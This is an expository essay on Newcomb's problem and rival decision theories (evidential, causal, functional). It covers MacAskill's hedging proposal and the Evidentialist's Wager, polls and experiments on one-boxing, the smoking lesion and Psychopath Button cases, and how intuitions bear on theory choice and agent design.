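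MacAskill rejects this explanation of his own judgements. He says he would still take one box in the gum case, and both boxes in the reversed case, if ten thousand children's lives replaced the gum. But that change raises the threshold in the gum case only to about one in a hundred. Many people would have that much doubt about a predictor who never seems to fail, so a much larger prize in the transparent box would be a better test.

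### Smoking, and a button that kills psychopaths

MacAskill uses hedging to explain why people seem to follow CDT in some cases and EDT in others. The usual example of people seeming to follow EDT is the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is almost sure he isn't one, but he thinks only a psychopath would press the button. CDT's usual formula tells him to press, since he is probably not a psychopath, but most people who discuss the case think he shouldn't.

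For a hedger, the stakes explain the difference between this case and the smoking lesion. Paul stands to gain a somewhat better world and, going by the evidence his act would give him, to lose his life. The smoker has less to lose by EDT's standard relative to the pleasure of smoking. In Schwarz's toy model, EDT favours abstaining by 5 and CDT favours smoking by 1, so a hedger abstains only if

5e > 1 − e

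which means a credence in EDT of more than one in six. Someone with a credence of one in ten would smoke, refuse the sure $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and be consistent throughout.

If this explanation is right, raising the stakes should change people's minds about smoking. MacAskill imagines a lesion that makes people smoke before they are 35 and burst into flames on their 35th birthday, dying in agony after several hours. Smoking itself does no harm. The day before her 35th birthday, a woman who has never much wanted to smoke feels a whim to try a cigarette. MacAskill thinks she clearly should resist it.

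But hedging has the same problem as Ninan's explanation. If cancer were a thousand times as bad as missing the pleasure of smoking, instead of ten times, a hedger would abstain even with a credence in EDT of only one in 600. MacAskill would answer that people picture a modest increase in the risk of a disease, not a certain and horrible death. That may be true, but nobody has asked them.

### What the polls and experiments show

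MacAskill and colleagues report that they and some co-authors ran a study in which people were more likely to take one box if the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. This is the most direct evidence there is, but nobody outside the project can assess it, because the study appears to be unpublished and they describe the result in one sentence, without figures, a description of the method or a reference.

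The result would also be easy to misread, because the share of one-boxers could fall as K rose even if nobody was hedging. This would happen in a group of people who all followed EDT but disagreed about how accurate the predictor was. Those who thought it 60 per cent accurate would switch to both boxes at $200,000, and those who thought it 80 per cent accurate would switch at $600,000, so the share would fall step by step.

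Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the Wager, had earlier tried to measure individual switching points with a poll on LessWrong. Shulman's *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* distinguishes the question of whether you would take one box from the question of which decision theory is best. A person who gives one-boxing theories a one-in-ten chance of being right might take one box at 1,000 to 1 but not at 2 to 1. Shulman therefore asked readers for the lowest ratio of the two sums at which they would take one box, given their current beliefs.

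One early respondent commented that they were surprised most people were more confident in one-boxing than they were themselves. The comments also show that people understood the question very differently. Five respondents eventually said they would take one box at 1 to 1. This is hard to defend, because with $1,000 at stake in each box, a one-boxer can win at most $1,000, and a two-boxer is sure of at least that much.

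Some readers took the answer to mean "at any ratio above 1 to 1". Others gave reasons that had little to do with the amounts, such as being easy for a future predictor to read, or the value of taking a risk to prove a point. One reader had defended taking one box whenever the closed box might hold *at least* as much as the other, but then noticed that "more than" was just as simple a rule and had no disadvantage. The respondents also came from a forum where one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by nine to one, so even a careful version of the poll would be weak evidence about anyone else.

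Shulman was also thinking of the decision theorists in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, who favoured two boxes by 19 to 8. That is a clear lead, but far short of the thousand-to-one confidence in CDT that a hedger would need to take both boxes at the usual sums. If you matched your credence in EDT to their votes, 8 out of 27, you would take one box until the sure sum reached about $290,000. One reader replied that two-boxers may already have allowed for their uncertainty, in which case they must be extremely sure of their theory. A simpler possibility is that they reported which theory they accept and would hedge, if at all, only if they faced the choice for real.

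The experiments described earlier used very different ratios, though none of them varied the ratio while keeping everything else the same.

| Experiment | M divided by K | What people played for | One-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues, first experiment | 1,000 | Imaginary money | 85% |
| Greene and colleagues, second experiment | 1,000 | Imaginary money | 34% |
| Shafir and Tversky | 12.5 | Points worth about a dollar | 65% |
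| Naito and Shirado, first two studies (AI predictor) | 3 | Real money, up to $4 | 41–45% |

The two experiments by Greene and colleagues used similar ratios, but their results differ from each other by more than either differs from the results of experiments with much lower ratios. How an experimenter describes the predictor and checks people's understanding can evidently matter more than changing the ratio from 1,000 to 3.

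The low ratios help to separate hedging from causal doubt. Shafir and Tversky's participants would have needed either an 11 per cent suspicion that their choice affected the points or an 11 per cent credence in EDT. The credence seems more plausible, at least as a rough description of people who found both arguments appealing. But neither the suspicion nor the credence can explain much of the one-boxing that Naito and Shirado found, because at the average accuracy people attributed to the AI, even someone certain of EDT should take both boxes.

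### Ratio, size and real money

Multiplying both sums by the same number leaves all these thresholds unchanged if each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. One of Shulman's readers said they would be much more willing to risk a sure $1,000 for $1,000,000 than a sure $1,000,000 for $1,000,000,000. The ratio is the same, but a first million changes most people's lives far more than another million added to hundreds of millions. Suppose you have $50,000 and every doubling of your wealth is worth the same to you. Then gaining $1,000 is worth less than a hundredth as much as gaining a million, while gaining a million is worth nearly a third as much as gaining a billion. Shulman told readers to keep the sure sum at $1,000, and a reply in the same thread said to treat the payoffs as units of value instead of dollars. MacAskill's examples use lives for a similar reason, since saving two million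 people is plausibly twice as good as saving one million.

Large sure sums are particularly misleading because people dislike risk. In Nozick's $979,000 case, taking one box carries a 1 per cent chance of leaving with nothing, while taking both guarantees at least $979,000. The person with $50,000 would switch to both boxes at about $960,000 while still following EDT. Nozick thought that certainty has a value of its own, so that people care more about going from a 90 per cent chance to certainty than from 80 per cent to 90. That would lower the switching point further, even for someone who gives CDT no weight.

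No experimenter can afford to pay out the standard prizes. Naito and Shirado reduced the larger prize to $3 so that they could use real money and still make the sure dollar worth having. But a participant may give up a real dollar out of curiosity or to see whether the machine was right, while someone asked about an imaginary $979,000 doesn't risk losing any money. Experimenters could pay one randomly chosen participant a few thousand dollars and tell everyone beforehand that their choice would count if they were selected. That would at least make the sums large enough to outweigh curiosity.

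### A test that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment would find the sum at which each person switches from one box to both, and not just how many people one-box at a given ratio. With M fixed, the experimenter would raise K in steps. Participants would also say how accurate they thought the predictor was for each choice, and how likely they thought it that choosing could change what was in the box. If someone's money is worth the same to them throughout, the explanations predict different switching points:

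- A follower of EDT switches at (2R − 1)M.
- A follower of CDT with causal doubts switches at c(2R − 1)M.
- A hedger with no causal doubts switches at e(2R − 1)M.

Suppose a participant thinks that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and that their own choice has a 2 per cent chance of influencing whether the million-dollar prize is in the box. Causal doubt would lead them to switch from one box to two when the guaranteed amount reached $19,600, and EDT would lead them to switch at $980,000. If they switched at $200,000, neither alone would explain it, but causal doubt combined with a credence of nearly 19 per cent in EDT would.

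That alone would not prove that they were hedging, because some value of e would fit any switching point between the two. The experimenter would also need to change one doubt at a time. Half the participants could learn exactly how the predictor worked and watch someone lock up the box before they chose, which should reduce causal doubt. Separately, half could read a good argument for CDT that contained no new information about the boxes. If the locked box lowered people's switching points in proportion to their doubts, causal doubt would explain much of the effect. If the argument lowered them while people's beliefs about the box stayed the same, that would support the hedging explanation.

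Another version could raise the stakes for EDT alone. The day before, a group of people similar to the participant would have faced the same choice, and the experimenters would have paid the group's winnings to a charity the participant cared about. The participant's own choice would then be evidence about what the group had chosen. A hedger should be more willing to take one box if the group had a thousand members than if it had ten. Someone who only suspected a trick with their own box should not care about the group's size, because no trick could change yesterday's payments.

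### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues base their main argument on this way of raising the stakes. In their Moral Newcomb problem, the transparent box holds one dose of a life-saving cure and the closed box holds ten doses or none. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Taking one box is better by 0.98 × 10 − 1 = 8.8 lives under EDT, while taking both is better by one life under CDT. Someone who hedges between the two theories with 1 per cent credence in EDT would take both boxes, because the stakes for EDT are only 8.8 times those for CDT and would have to be 99 times as high to offset the low credence.

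But you are probably not the only one who faces such choices. The universe may be very large and the future very long, so there may be many other people who face them, some of whom will think about these problems as you do. Your choice is evidence about theirs. If you care about everyone's lives equally, then under EDT you count the people they save as well as the ones you save, while under CDT you count only the ones you save, because you can't affect what the others do.

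The correlation can be weak. Suppose that your taking one box makes it just one percentage point more likely that each of these people does the same. Someone who takes one box saves 8.8 more lives on average than someone who takes both, so each of them adds 0.088 lives to EDT's side of the calculation. To get from 8.8 to 99 takes

(99 − 8.8) / 0.088 = 1,025 people

MacAskill and colleagues think it reasonable to expect far more than that. They cite philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future human lives. They conclude that altruistic people who are unsure about decision theory should usually act as EDT recommends, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be right. The argument works equally well for FDT, which also takes such correlations into account.

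Correlations don't always raise the stakes for EDT. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, you choose between a sure $10,000 for a good charity and a closed box with $20,000 or nothing. You have an evil twin who faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as you do, and gives the winnings to a cause that cancels out your charity's work dollar for dollar. The twin reduces EDT's preference for one box from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT's preference for both stays at $10,000. If people who tend to do the opposite of what you do outnumbered those who choose as you do, EDT might even recommend both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think you should expect more people to resemble you than to oppose you, and that an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence.

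In an infinite universe, infinitely many people would be saved whatever you chose, so ordinary arithmetic gives EDT no reason to prefer either option, even though the endless copies of you would seem to help the argument. MacAskill and colleagues instead compare the expected number of lives saved within larger and larger regions around you. If one choice has the higher expected number in every region beyond a certain size, it is better. They admit that this rule has a serious drawback, because it can rank one world above another when both contain the same people with equally good lives and differ only in where those people are.

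The Wager probably doesn't explain why people are drawn to one box, because few of them can be thinking about distant strangers who think like them. It also gives someone who only wants the million for themselves little reason to take one box. But it shows how much anyone who accepts hedging could be committed to.

### Objections to hedging

Hedging requires a common scale for the two theories, and such scales are hard to find in ethics. If you are torn between a theory on which you should kill one person to save five and a theory on which you should not, neither includes a way to compare how bad it is to break its rule with how bad it is to break the other's. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the comparison is easier in decision theory. EDT and CDT can assign the same value to every outcome and differ only in which probabilities they use, so a life saved counts the same in both calculations.

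That is the natural scale, but a critic might suspect that it favours EDT in a world full of correlated people. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the existence of the evil twin lowers the stakes for EDT on the same scale. The critic could instead treat the theories equally by rescaling their values so that the gap between the two options is the same for both. The amounts at stake would then no longer matter, and you would always follow whichever theory you thought more likely. This seems wrong in the gum case, where someone with 51 per cent credence in CDT would have to risk a million lives for a stick of gum.

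A harder problem is that a very small credence in EDT can decide what you do if your choice is correlated with enough other people's choices. At the weak correlation in the Wager, about 11 billion people, roughly a millionth of Bostrom's figure for Earth, would be enough for a one-in-a-billion credence to do this. MacAskill and colleagues say that in an infinite universe any credence above zero is enough. By the same reasoning, any far-fetched decision theory would decide what you do if it implied that enough was at stake.

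Readers of MacAskill's forum post compared this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over. MacAskill replied that every attempt to allow for uncertainty about norms faces this difficulty. He suggested that anyone who responds to the mugger by putting an upper limit on value should do the same when weighing decision theories. But such a limit would also weaken the Wager, because beyond some point additional correlated people would add almost nothing to the stakes for EDT.

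The remaining objection is that hedging is itself a theory about how to choose, and you might be wrong about it. Under one rival, My Favourite Theory, you follow whichever decision theory you find most credible and ignore the stakes. If you are unsure which of the two to use, you seem to need a third theory to choose between them, then a fourth, and so on. In the forum post, MacAskill accepted the regress but argued that it is harmless. The later paper calls it a major challenge and assumes that someone will find a solution. Nozick avoids this regress because his weights do not express uncertainty, but he has to explain where they come from.

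## Which theory human judgements fit, and whether the fit is evidence

Nozick's weights could come from people's judgements about particular cases. He wanted a theory with room for both kinds of reasoning partly because people find both persuasive in Newcomb's problem. Other philosophers use cases to eliminate theories. They describe a situation, say that one answer is obvious, and reject any theory that gives the other. The strength of this method depends on which answers people actually find obvious, and on whether finding an answer obvious is evidence that it is right.

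### Six cases

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which you are dying in the desert. A driver will take you to the city if you promise to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether you are lying. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use in *Functional Decision Theory*, dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once she has driven you to the city, should you pay her?

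Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is your exact psychological copy. You can't communicate, but you both know you reason the same way. If you both cooperate, you each get $1,000,000. If you both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction.

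The table compares these two cases with four others. The hedger in the table gives EDT a 10% chance of being right and CDT a 90% chance. The smoker's payoffs come from Schwarz's toy model.

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT | Hedger | Common intuition | Evidence for the intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both | One box | One box | Divided | Polls and experiments |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Both | Both | Leave the $1,000 | Both | Both | Philosophers' reports |
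| Smoking lesion | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Philosophers' reports |
| Psychopath Button | Don't press | Press | Depends on the details | Don't press | Don't press | Philosophers' reports |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, now in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay | Don't pay | Pay | Philosophers' reports |
| Dilemma against a copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Divided | Philosophers' reports |

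Newcomb's problem is the only case where the answers come from asking the public. Two experiments come close to testing other rows of the table. Shafir and Tversky's players faced a prisoner's dilemma against strangers rather than copies of themselves. Quattrone and Tversky's students were in a position much like the smoker's, but most of them acted in the way that would be good news about their health.

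Four of the cases reportedly have an agreed answer, but no theory that uses only probabilities and payoffs can match all four. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker's choice is the same as the choice between transparent boxes. The driver rescues you if she expects you to pay once you are safe, and the predictor fills the box if it expects you to leave the $1,000 once you see the million. In both cases, you already have something worth $1,000,000, and giving up $1,000 can't affect whether you have it. Yet many people think you should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes.

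So the highest possible score is three out of four. The hedger scores three, EDT and CDT score two each, and FDT scores two, or three if it recommends leaving the button alone.

### How FDT reaches its answers

CDT evaluates a physical act, and EDT evaluates the news that you have performed it. FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), evaluates the output of your decision algorithm. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) gives the rule as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

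Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, you can be confident that the other does too, although neither affects the other. Both displays depend on the same mathematical function, a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. They think a reliable predictor is like the second calculator, because it contains an accurate model of how you decide.

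In the notation used for EDT and CDT, FDT's formula is

F(A) = Σ P(S | do(D = A)) × u(A, S)

where D stands for the output of your algorithm. The operator "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it to describe interventions on causes. Here it means that you set D to A in your model of the world, update everything that depends on D, and leave the rest alone. CDT, in Pearl's version, applies "do" to the physical act instead.

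Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. You begin by setting D to "one box". Your body then takes one box, and the predictor's model of you probably gives the same output, so the closed box has a 99 per cent chance of being full. You then set D to "both", and the chance that the box is full falls to 1 per cent. The two values are

F(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

F(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

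and your algorithm outputs "one box". Nothing in this calculation requires a signal to travel from your choice to the earlier prediction.

EDT gives the same two figures. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the theories by giving the smoking lesion problem the same numbers as Newcomb's problem. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000, and the lesion causes cancer 99 per cent of the time. EDT recommends not smoking for the same reason it recommends taking one box. But FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't contain a model of your reasoning, so changing D doesn't change the probability of cancer.

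They support this distinction by imagining that a follower of CDT can bind herself in advance. She would gladly commit to one-boxing before the predictor studies her, because that would make a full box more likely. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would do nothing for her health. So even by CDT's standards, the cases differ in a way that matters before the choice. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still deny that the difference matters once the boxes are full or empty.

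With these matched sums, the hedger no longer agrees with FDT. Any credence in EDT above about one in a thousand makes a hedger give up smoking as well as take one box. If people still took one box and smoked, that would count in favour of FDT over hedging, but nobody seems to have asked them about both problems with matched sums.

### Can the same algorithm have a different output?

If your algorithm is deterministic and outputs "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6,288 and 1,048 make 7,336. Under FDT, you work out the value of taking both boxes by supposing that the same algorithm, given the same inputs, outputs "both". That supposition is a contradiction, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that the closed box would be full and that it would be empty. Defenders of FDT need a principled way to conclude that it would probably be empty.

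CDT has an easier task, because experiments can reveal what causes what. You can push a barometer's needle and see whether a storm follows, but you can't make an algorithm produce an output it doesn't produce. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general method for finding what depends on an algorithm's output, and in their examples they supply the dependencies themselves. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, but they regard it as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

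The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because they usually don't know that a conjecture is true when they suppose that it is false. A follower of FDT who has worked out that she takes one box already knows her algorithm's output, and must still suppose that it is different.

*A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026), a LessWrong post from October, sharpens the objection by arguing that the problem is philosophical as well as difficult. If a mathematical theory is strong enough to prove the output of any program that halts, supposing a different output contradicts something the theory can prove. jessicata concludes that the counterfactuals FDT needs don't exist and that FDT is therefore ill-defined. The criticism applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, not to every theory that recommends one box on similar grounds.

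The short story *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, November 2026) makes a related point. A customer sues a robot that promised to take the shortest route and arrived after an hour. The customer has found a 15-minute route, but the robot answers that this route would have taken six hours if the robot had chosen it. Because the robot is deterministic, it could not have chosen that route, so nobody can compare its claim with what would really have happened. This difficulty affects any deterministic agent that compares its options, not only one that follows FDT, because the agent has to consider acts that it will not perform.

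It is also unclear when two systems run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes two calculators that show the same digits, except that one shows a minus sign whenever the other doesn't. They run the same algorithm if the sign marks negative numbers on one and positive numbers on the other, but different algorithms if it means the same on both. He thinks there may be no fact about which interpretation is right. A defender of FDT could count two systems as running the same algorithm whenever the outputs of one can be translated into those of the other, but would then need to say which translations are allowed. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Benjamin Levinstein and Soares accept that a full statement of FDT needs accounts of both logical counterfactuals and similarity between algorithms.

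Even with both accounts, FDT would come in two versions, one in which agents choose acts and one in which they choose policies, which are rules for what to do given each thing they might observe. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who know their own serial numbers. If at least one pays $1, everyone who hasn't paid gets $1,000,000, and those who pay get nothing. Agents who choose policies would designate one volunteer to pay the dollar. Agents who choose acts would probably all keep their dollar and get nothing. The policy version works only if everyone picks the same volunteer, and FDT does not specify how to choose among 1,000 equally good policies.

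These problems hardly affect FDT's verdict in the exact-copy case, since everyone can see that the agent and the copy run the same algorithm. They matter more when the connection is unclear, because FDT then gives no answer until someone decides what depends on the algorithm, and that person may rely on the intuition that the theory is supposed to explain. A match with intuition reached this way is weak support for FDT.

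### Where the theories and the intuitions diverge

The Psychopath Button shows this uncertainty. Andy Egan introduced the case in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT, and Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, puts numbers on it. Pressing is worth −90 if you are a psychopath, because you die, and +10 if you aren't. Not pressing is worth nothing either way. If p is your probability that you are a psychopath, then

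U(press) = −90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 100p

so CDT recommends pressing whenever p is below 0.1. EDT values pressing at about −90, because you are almost certain that only a psychopath would do it.

CDT's advice here changes once you decide to follow it. If you decide to press, p rises almost to 1 and not pressing becomes the better option under CDT, but if you decide not to press, p falls almost to 0 and pressing becomes better. Jeffrey had suggested that a rational choice must be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once you have settled on it. Neither option passes this test, yet Wedgwood thinks it is clearly rational not to press.

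FDT's recommendation depends on how psychopaths differ from other people. If being a psychopath is like having the lesion and everyone uses the same algorithm, p stays fixed and FDT agrees with CDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares, in their formal model of the lesion, give people with and without it different algorithms. Suppose psychopaths likewise have their own algorithm, and you are unknowingly running it. Its output affects only what psychopaths do, so pressing can only bring you −90, and FDT recommends not pressing.

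Hedging gives the reported answer in this case only for some credences. If p is 1 per cent, pressing has a value of 9 under CDT, and a hedger refrains if their credence in EDT is above one in eleven. In Schwarz's toy model, the hedger smokes only if that credence is below one in six. The hedger in the table has a credence between these two thresholds, but someone with a credence of one in twenty would press the button, and someone with a credence of one in four would give up smoking. A theory that can be adjusted in this way will match more intuitions than one that can't, so each match is weaker evidence for it.

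The hedger's score also depends on leaving FDT out. Under FDT, being someone who leaves the $1,000 beside a visible million is worth about $979,000 more than being someone who takes it. A hedger who gave FDT little more than a one-in-a-thousand chance would therefore leave the $1,000, which goes against the common intuition. They would also pay the driver, which agrees with the common intuition.

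FDT departs furthest from common opinion in its advice about the transparent boxes. Under FDT, you should leave the $1,000 even though you can see the million, because if your algorithm output "both", you would probably be looking at an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares admit some temptation to take the $1,000, but answer that people who would give in to it seldom find the million in the box. Schwarz, in a critique of their paper, agrees that those people usually end up poorer but denies that this makes it rational to leave the $1,000.

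EDT disagrees with common opinion about the smoking lesion problem, though the tickle defence may remove the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to abandon the example, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They prefer a case in which the tickle defence does not help EDT.

You have heard that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to your house. An honest predictor, who knows whether they have, sends you a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you will not. Once you have the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound and refusing would prove that it is infested, so EDT recommends paying. But payers are just as likely as refusers to have termites. If the probability of termites is t, the habit of paying costs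 you an average of (1 − t) × $1,000. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

It isn't hard to construct a theory to fit a chosen set of intuitions. Wedgwood thinks that you should take both boxes and not press the button, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT recommends. His theory uses EDT's probabilities but measures each option only against the alternatives in the same state of the world. One simple way to do this is to measure from the midpoint between the two options' payoffs. Taking both boxes is then $500 above the midpoint whatever the closed box contains, and taking one is $500 below it. Pressing is 45 below the midpoint if you are a psychopath, and refraining is 5 below it if you aren't. Pressing would convince you that you are a psychopath and refraining would convince you that you aren't, so refraining scores better, at −5 against −45.

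### From one-boxing to a theory

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* sets out how someone might argue from people's choices to EDT. Greene and colleagues call it the Theory Choice Argument, and they state it in order to reject it:

1. Choosing one box reveals an evidential intuition.
2. If most people have an intuition about how to decide, that is a reason to adopt a theory that vindicates it.
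3. Most people choose one box.
4. So most people have an evidential intuition.
5. So we have a reason to adopt EDT.

Even some of EDT's opponents, including Gibbard, Harper and Joyce, have granted that one-boxing reveals an evidential intuition, but the evidence is against them. People also take one box because they suspect that the choice affects the money, because they haven't considered each possibility separately, or because they want to outwit the predictor. FDT gives yet another reason, and we can't tell from a single choice which reason someone acted on.

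The other cases could help answer this, since someone with a general evidential intuition should also abstain from smoking and refuse to pay the driver. Philosophers report that most people would smoke and pay, but those reports are hearsay and concern different people from those in the experiments. Nobody has shown that the same individuals take one box, smoke and pay.

Greene and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that most people take one box, because only a third did so in their second experiment. That result is enough to make the claim doubtful, but it doesn't show that most people take two boxes, since it comes from 92 people who answered one wording of the problem after a demanding set of questions. The proportion who take one box depends so much on the wording that an argument from what most people choose would support EDT on one wording but not on another.

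A causal decision theorist can't cite the two-box majority as support either. Most of those two-boxers gave no sign of having CDT's reasons, so their choice is no better evidence of a causal intuition than one-boxing is of an evidential one.

The remaining claim is that a shared intuition is a reason to adopt a theory. It doesn't depend on the results of any one experiment, and nearly everyone in the dispute relies on some version of it.

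### From a theory to most people's mistakes

The Evaluation Argument, also in Greene and colleagues' paper, goes in the opposite direction. It starts by assuming that CDT is correct, in which case you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Since most people take one, it concludes that most people choose wrongly.

The assumption about CDT is the point in dispute. Not every causal decision theorist accepts the next step, that CDT recommends taking both boxes. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that CDT, properly understood, recommends taking one. The claim about what most people do is as doubtful here as in the argument for EDT.

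Greene and colleagues think that, even if CDT is correct, their results could show at most that people seem to choose wrongly because they assume their choice affects the prediction. If it did, CDT would also recommend taking one box. On this view, one-boxers have a false belief but choose sensibly given that belief.

This account is charitable to some one-boxers, but it can't cover them all. Specialists who take one box don't believe they are affecting the prediction, so if CDT is correct, their mistake is about how to choose. A person who has just read that the machine made its prediction before the show may also be unreasonable to treat the prediction as still open, even if they then act sensibly.

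The Theory Choice Argument uses people's choices to correct theories, while the Evaluation Argument uses a theory to correct people's choices. Anyone who uses either argument has to decide whether the theory or the choices are more secure. Philosophers usually want to do some correcting in both directions.

### Intuitions as data

The best reason for using intuitions is that the other ways of judging decision theories aren't neutral. Average winnings favour EDT only if you compare people in the way EDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares say dominance has the same weakness. To say that one option dominates another, you have to decide what to hold fixed while you imagine switching between them. CDT holds the prediction fixed, while FDT holds fixed the link between the prediction and your algorithm, so each theory satisfies its own version of dominance. At some point you have to judge one way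 of imagining the options more reasonable than another, and that judgement is also an intuition.

You can treat intuitions as data without counting how many people share them. In the method that John Rawls named *reflective equilibrium*, you begin with judgements about cases and with general principles, and where they conflict you revise whichever you are less sure of. Wedgwood kept two judgements about cases and looked for a new principle, while Yudkowsky and Soares kept a principle and gave up the common judgement about the transparent boxes. Both are legitimate uses of the method, and they lead to incompatible theories. So you can use reflective equilibrium to check whether your own views fit together, but careful people who use it may still disagree. The method also gives little weight to first reactions in an online survey, because the respondents have had no chance to revise their views.

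Greene and colleagues mention the objection that people's decisions are systematically irrational, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others have documented. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show which answer to Newcomb's problem is biased. Psychologists can identify an error in arithmetic or probability because they know the right answer, but they have no such check here.

Inconsistent judgements are easier to detect without assuming that one theory is right. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people answer differently about the transparent boxes and the driver because of framing. With the boxes you picture the money left behind, and with the driver you picture dying in the desert. They find it hard to trust intuitions that vary with framing. But if framing discredits the intuition that you should take both boxes, it also discredits the intuition that you should pay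 the driver, which FDT also recommends.

They also mention that the hitchhiker story has a moral side, because not paying means betraying someone who saved your life. That may be the whole reason people think you should pay. If you care about keeping your promise, paying has a value that the $1,000 doesn't measure, and EDT and CDT may recommend it too. To remove this complication, a machine could do the driving and then destroy your payment. If people then said that you should keep the $1,000, the story would no longer be a problem for EDT or CDT.

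The change between Greene and colleagues' experiments is a different kind of sensitivity to wording. If their explanation is right, participants in the first experiment believed that their choice affected the money, and those in the second mostly didn't. People who give different answers to what they take to be different situations aren't being inconsistent. But in that case the first experiment didn't measure its participants' judgement of Newcomb's problem.

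This suggests a stricter test, under which an intuition supports a theory only if people would be less likely to have it if the theory were false. Someone who takes one box because of a tacit belief about causes would do so whichever theory was correct, so their choice is no evidence for EDT. The test also applies to two-boxing. If four questions about payoffs lead people to take both boxes merely by drawing attention to the extra $1,000 in each row, the questions would have that effect even if EDT were true.

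### Do experts judge better?

Some philosophers would discount the public's answers and rely on specialists, who mostly prefer two boxes. Specialists understand the question better, and they notice when two stories have the same structure.

It is unclear whether decision theorists are better than other people at judging which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether they were right. Nobody finds out whether taking both boxes was rational, because one-boxers and two-boxers already agree about who gets the money. Decision theorists do get feedback from colleagues and teachers, but it can spread a mistake as easily as correct it.

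Their agreement also depends on which experts you ask. LessWrong's readers mostly favour one box, and FDT came out of that community. But according to the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, only a handful of academic decision theorists accept FDT.

Most of the academics favour two boxes, but there is no consensus. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that EDT's verdict on Newcomb's problem isn't enough to show that it mismanages the news, partly because the right answer is still controversial. By the same reasoning, one-boxers can't refute CDT just by finding its verdict absurd. A case can count heavily against a theory only if people otherwise inclined to accept the theory also think its verdict is wrong. The Psychopath Button comes closer to meeting this standard than Newcomb's problem does, because Wedgwood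 rejects CDT's verdict on the button even though he accepts its verdict on the boxes.

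## From judging choices to designing decision procedures

Someone facing the boxes has to work out which act is rational. Someone who is building an agent, or who can change how they will choose later, has two further questions. The first is which disposition, or settled tendency to choose, earns the most in the situations the chooser will face. The second is which procedure to build, and the answer depends on what they can specify, how training will affect the procedure, and whether they want the agent to win as much as it can. People who disagree about the act can often agree about the disposition without relying on anyone's intuitions about the boxes.

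### Before and after the prediction

Suppose a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time will study you tomorrow. Today you can turn yourself into a firm one-boxer or a firm two-boxer. Your average winnings would then be

one-boxer: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

two-boxer: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT gives these figures for the two acts. In this case a follower of CDT accepts them too, because the kind of agent she becomes today will help cause tomorrow's prediction. She would pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer.

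Once the predictor has finished, she would pay nothing to be bound. On her theory, taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so she would pay up to that much to stay unbound. Her theory and aims haven't changed, but she can no longer influence the prediction.

She might not know whether the predictor has finished. Let h be her probability that the prediction is still to come. Binding herself gains $979,000 if it is and loses $1,000 if it isn't, so she should do it, if it is free, whenever

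979,000h > 1,000(1 − h)

or when h is above about 0.00102. That is the same threshold as for causal doubt and for hedging with a predictor this accurate.

A designer whose agent has yet to meet its predictor is in the position you were in today. She can accept CDT and still build a one-boxer, because building an agent is an act that affects what predictors will find when they examine the agent. By CDT's standard, the agent will still choose irrationally when it reaches the boxes, because it will leave $1,000 behind every time.

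Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to separate the questions in this way. In *Functional Decision Theory* they argue that an agent following FDT always acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it has no use for binding commitments. They also think that, in a class of problems they call fair, FDT is reflectively stable, meaning its followers would not want to replace it with another theory. CDT is not reflectively stable, because a follower who expects to meet predictors will want to stop following it.

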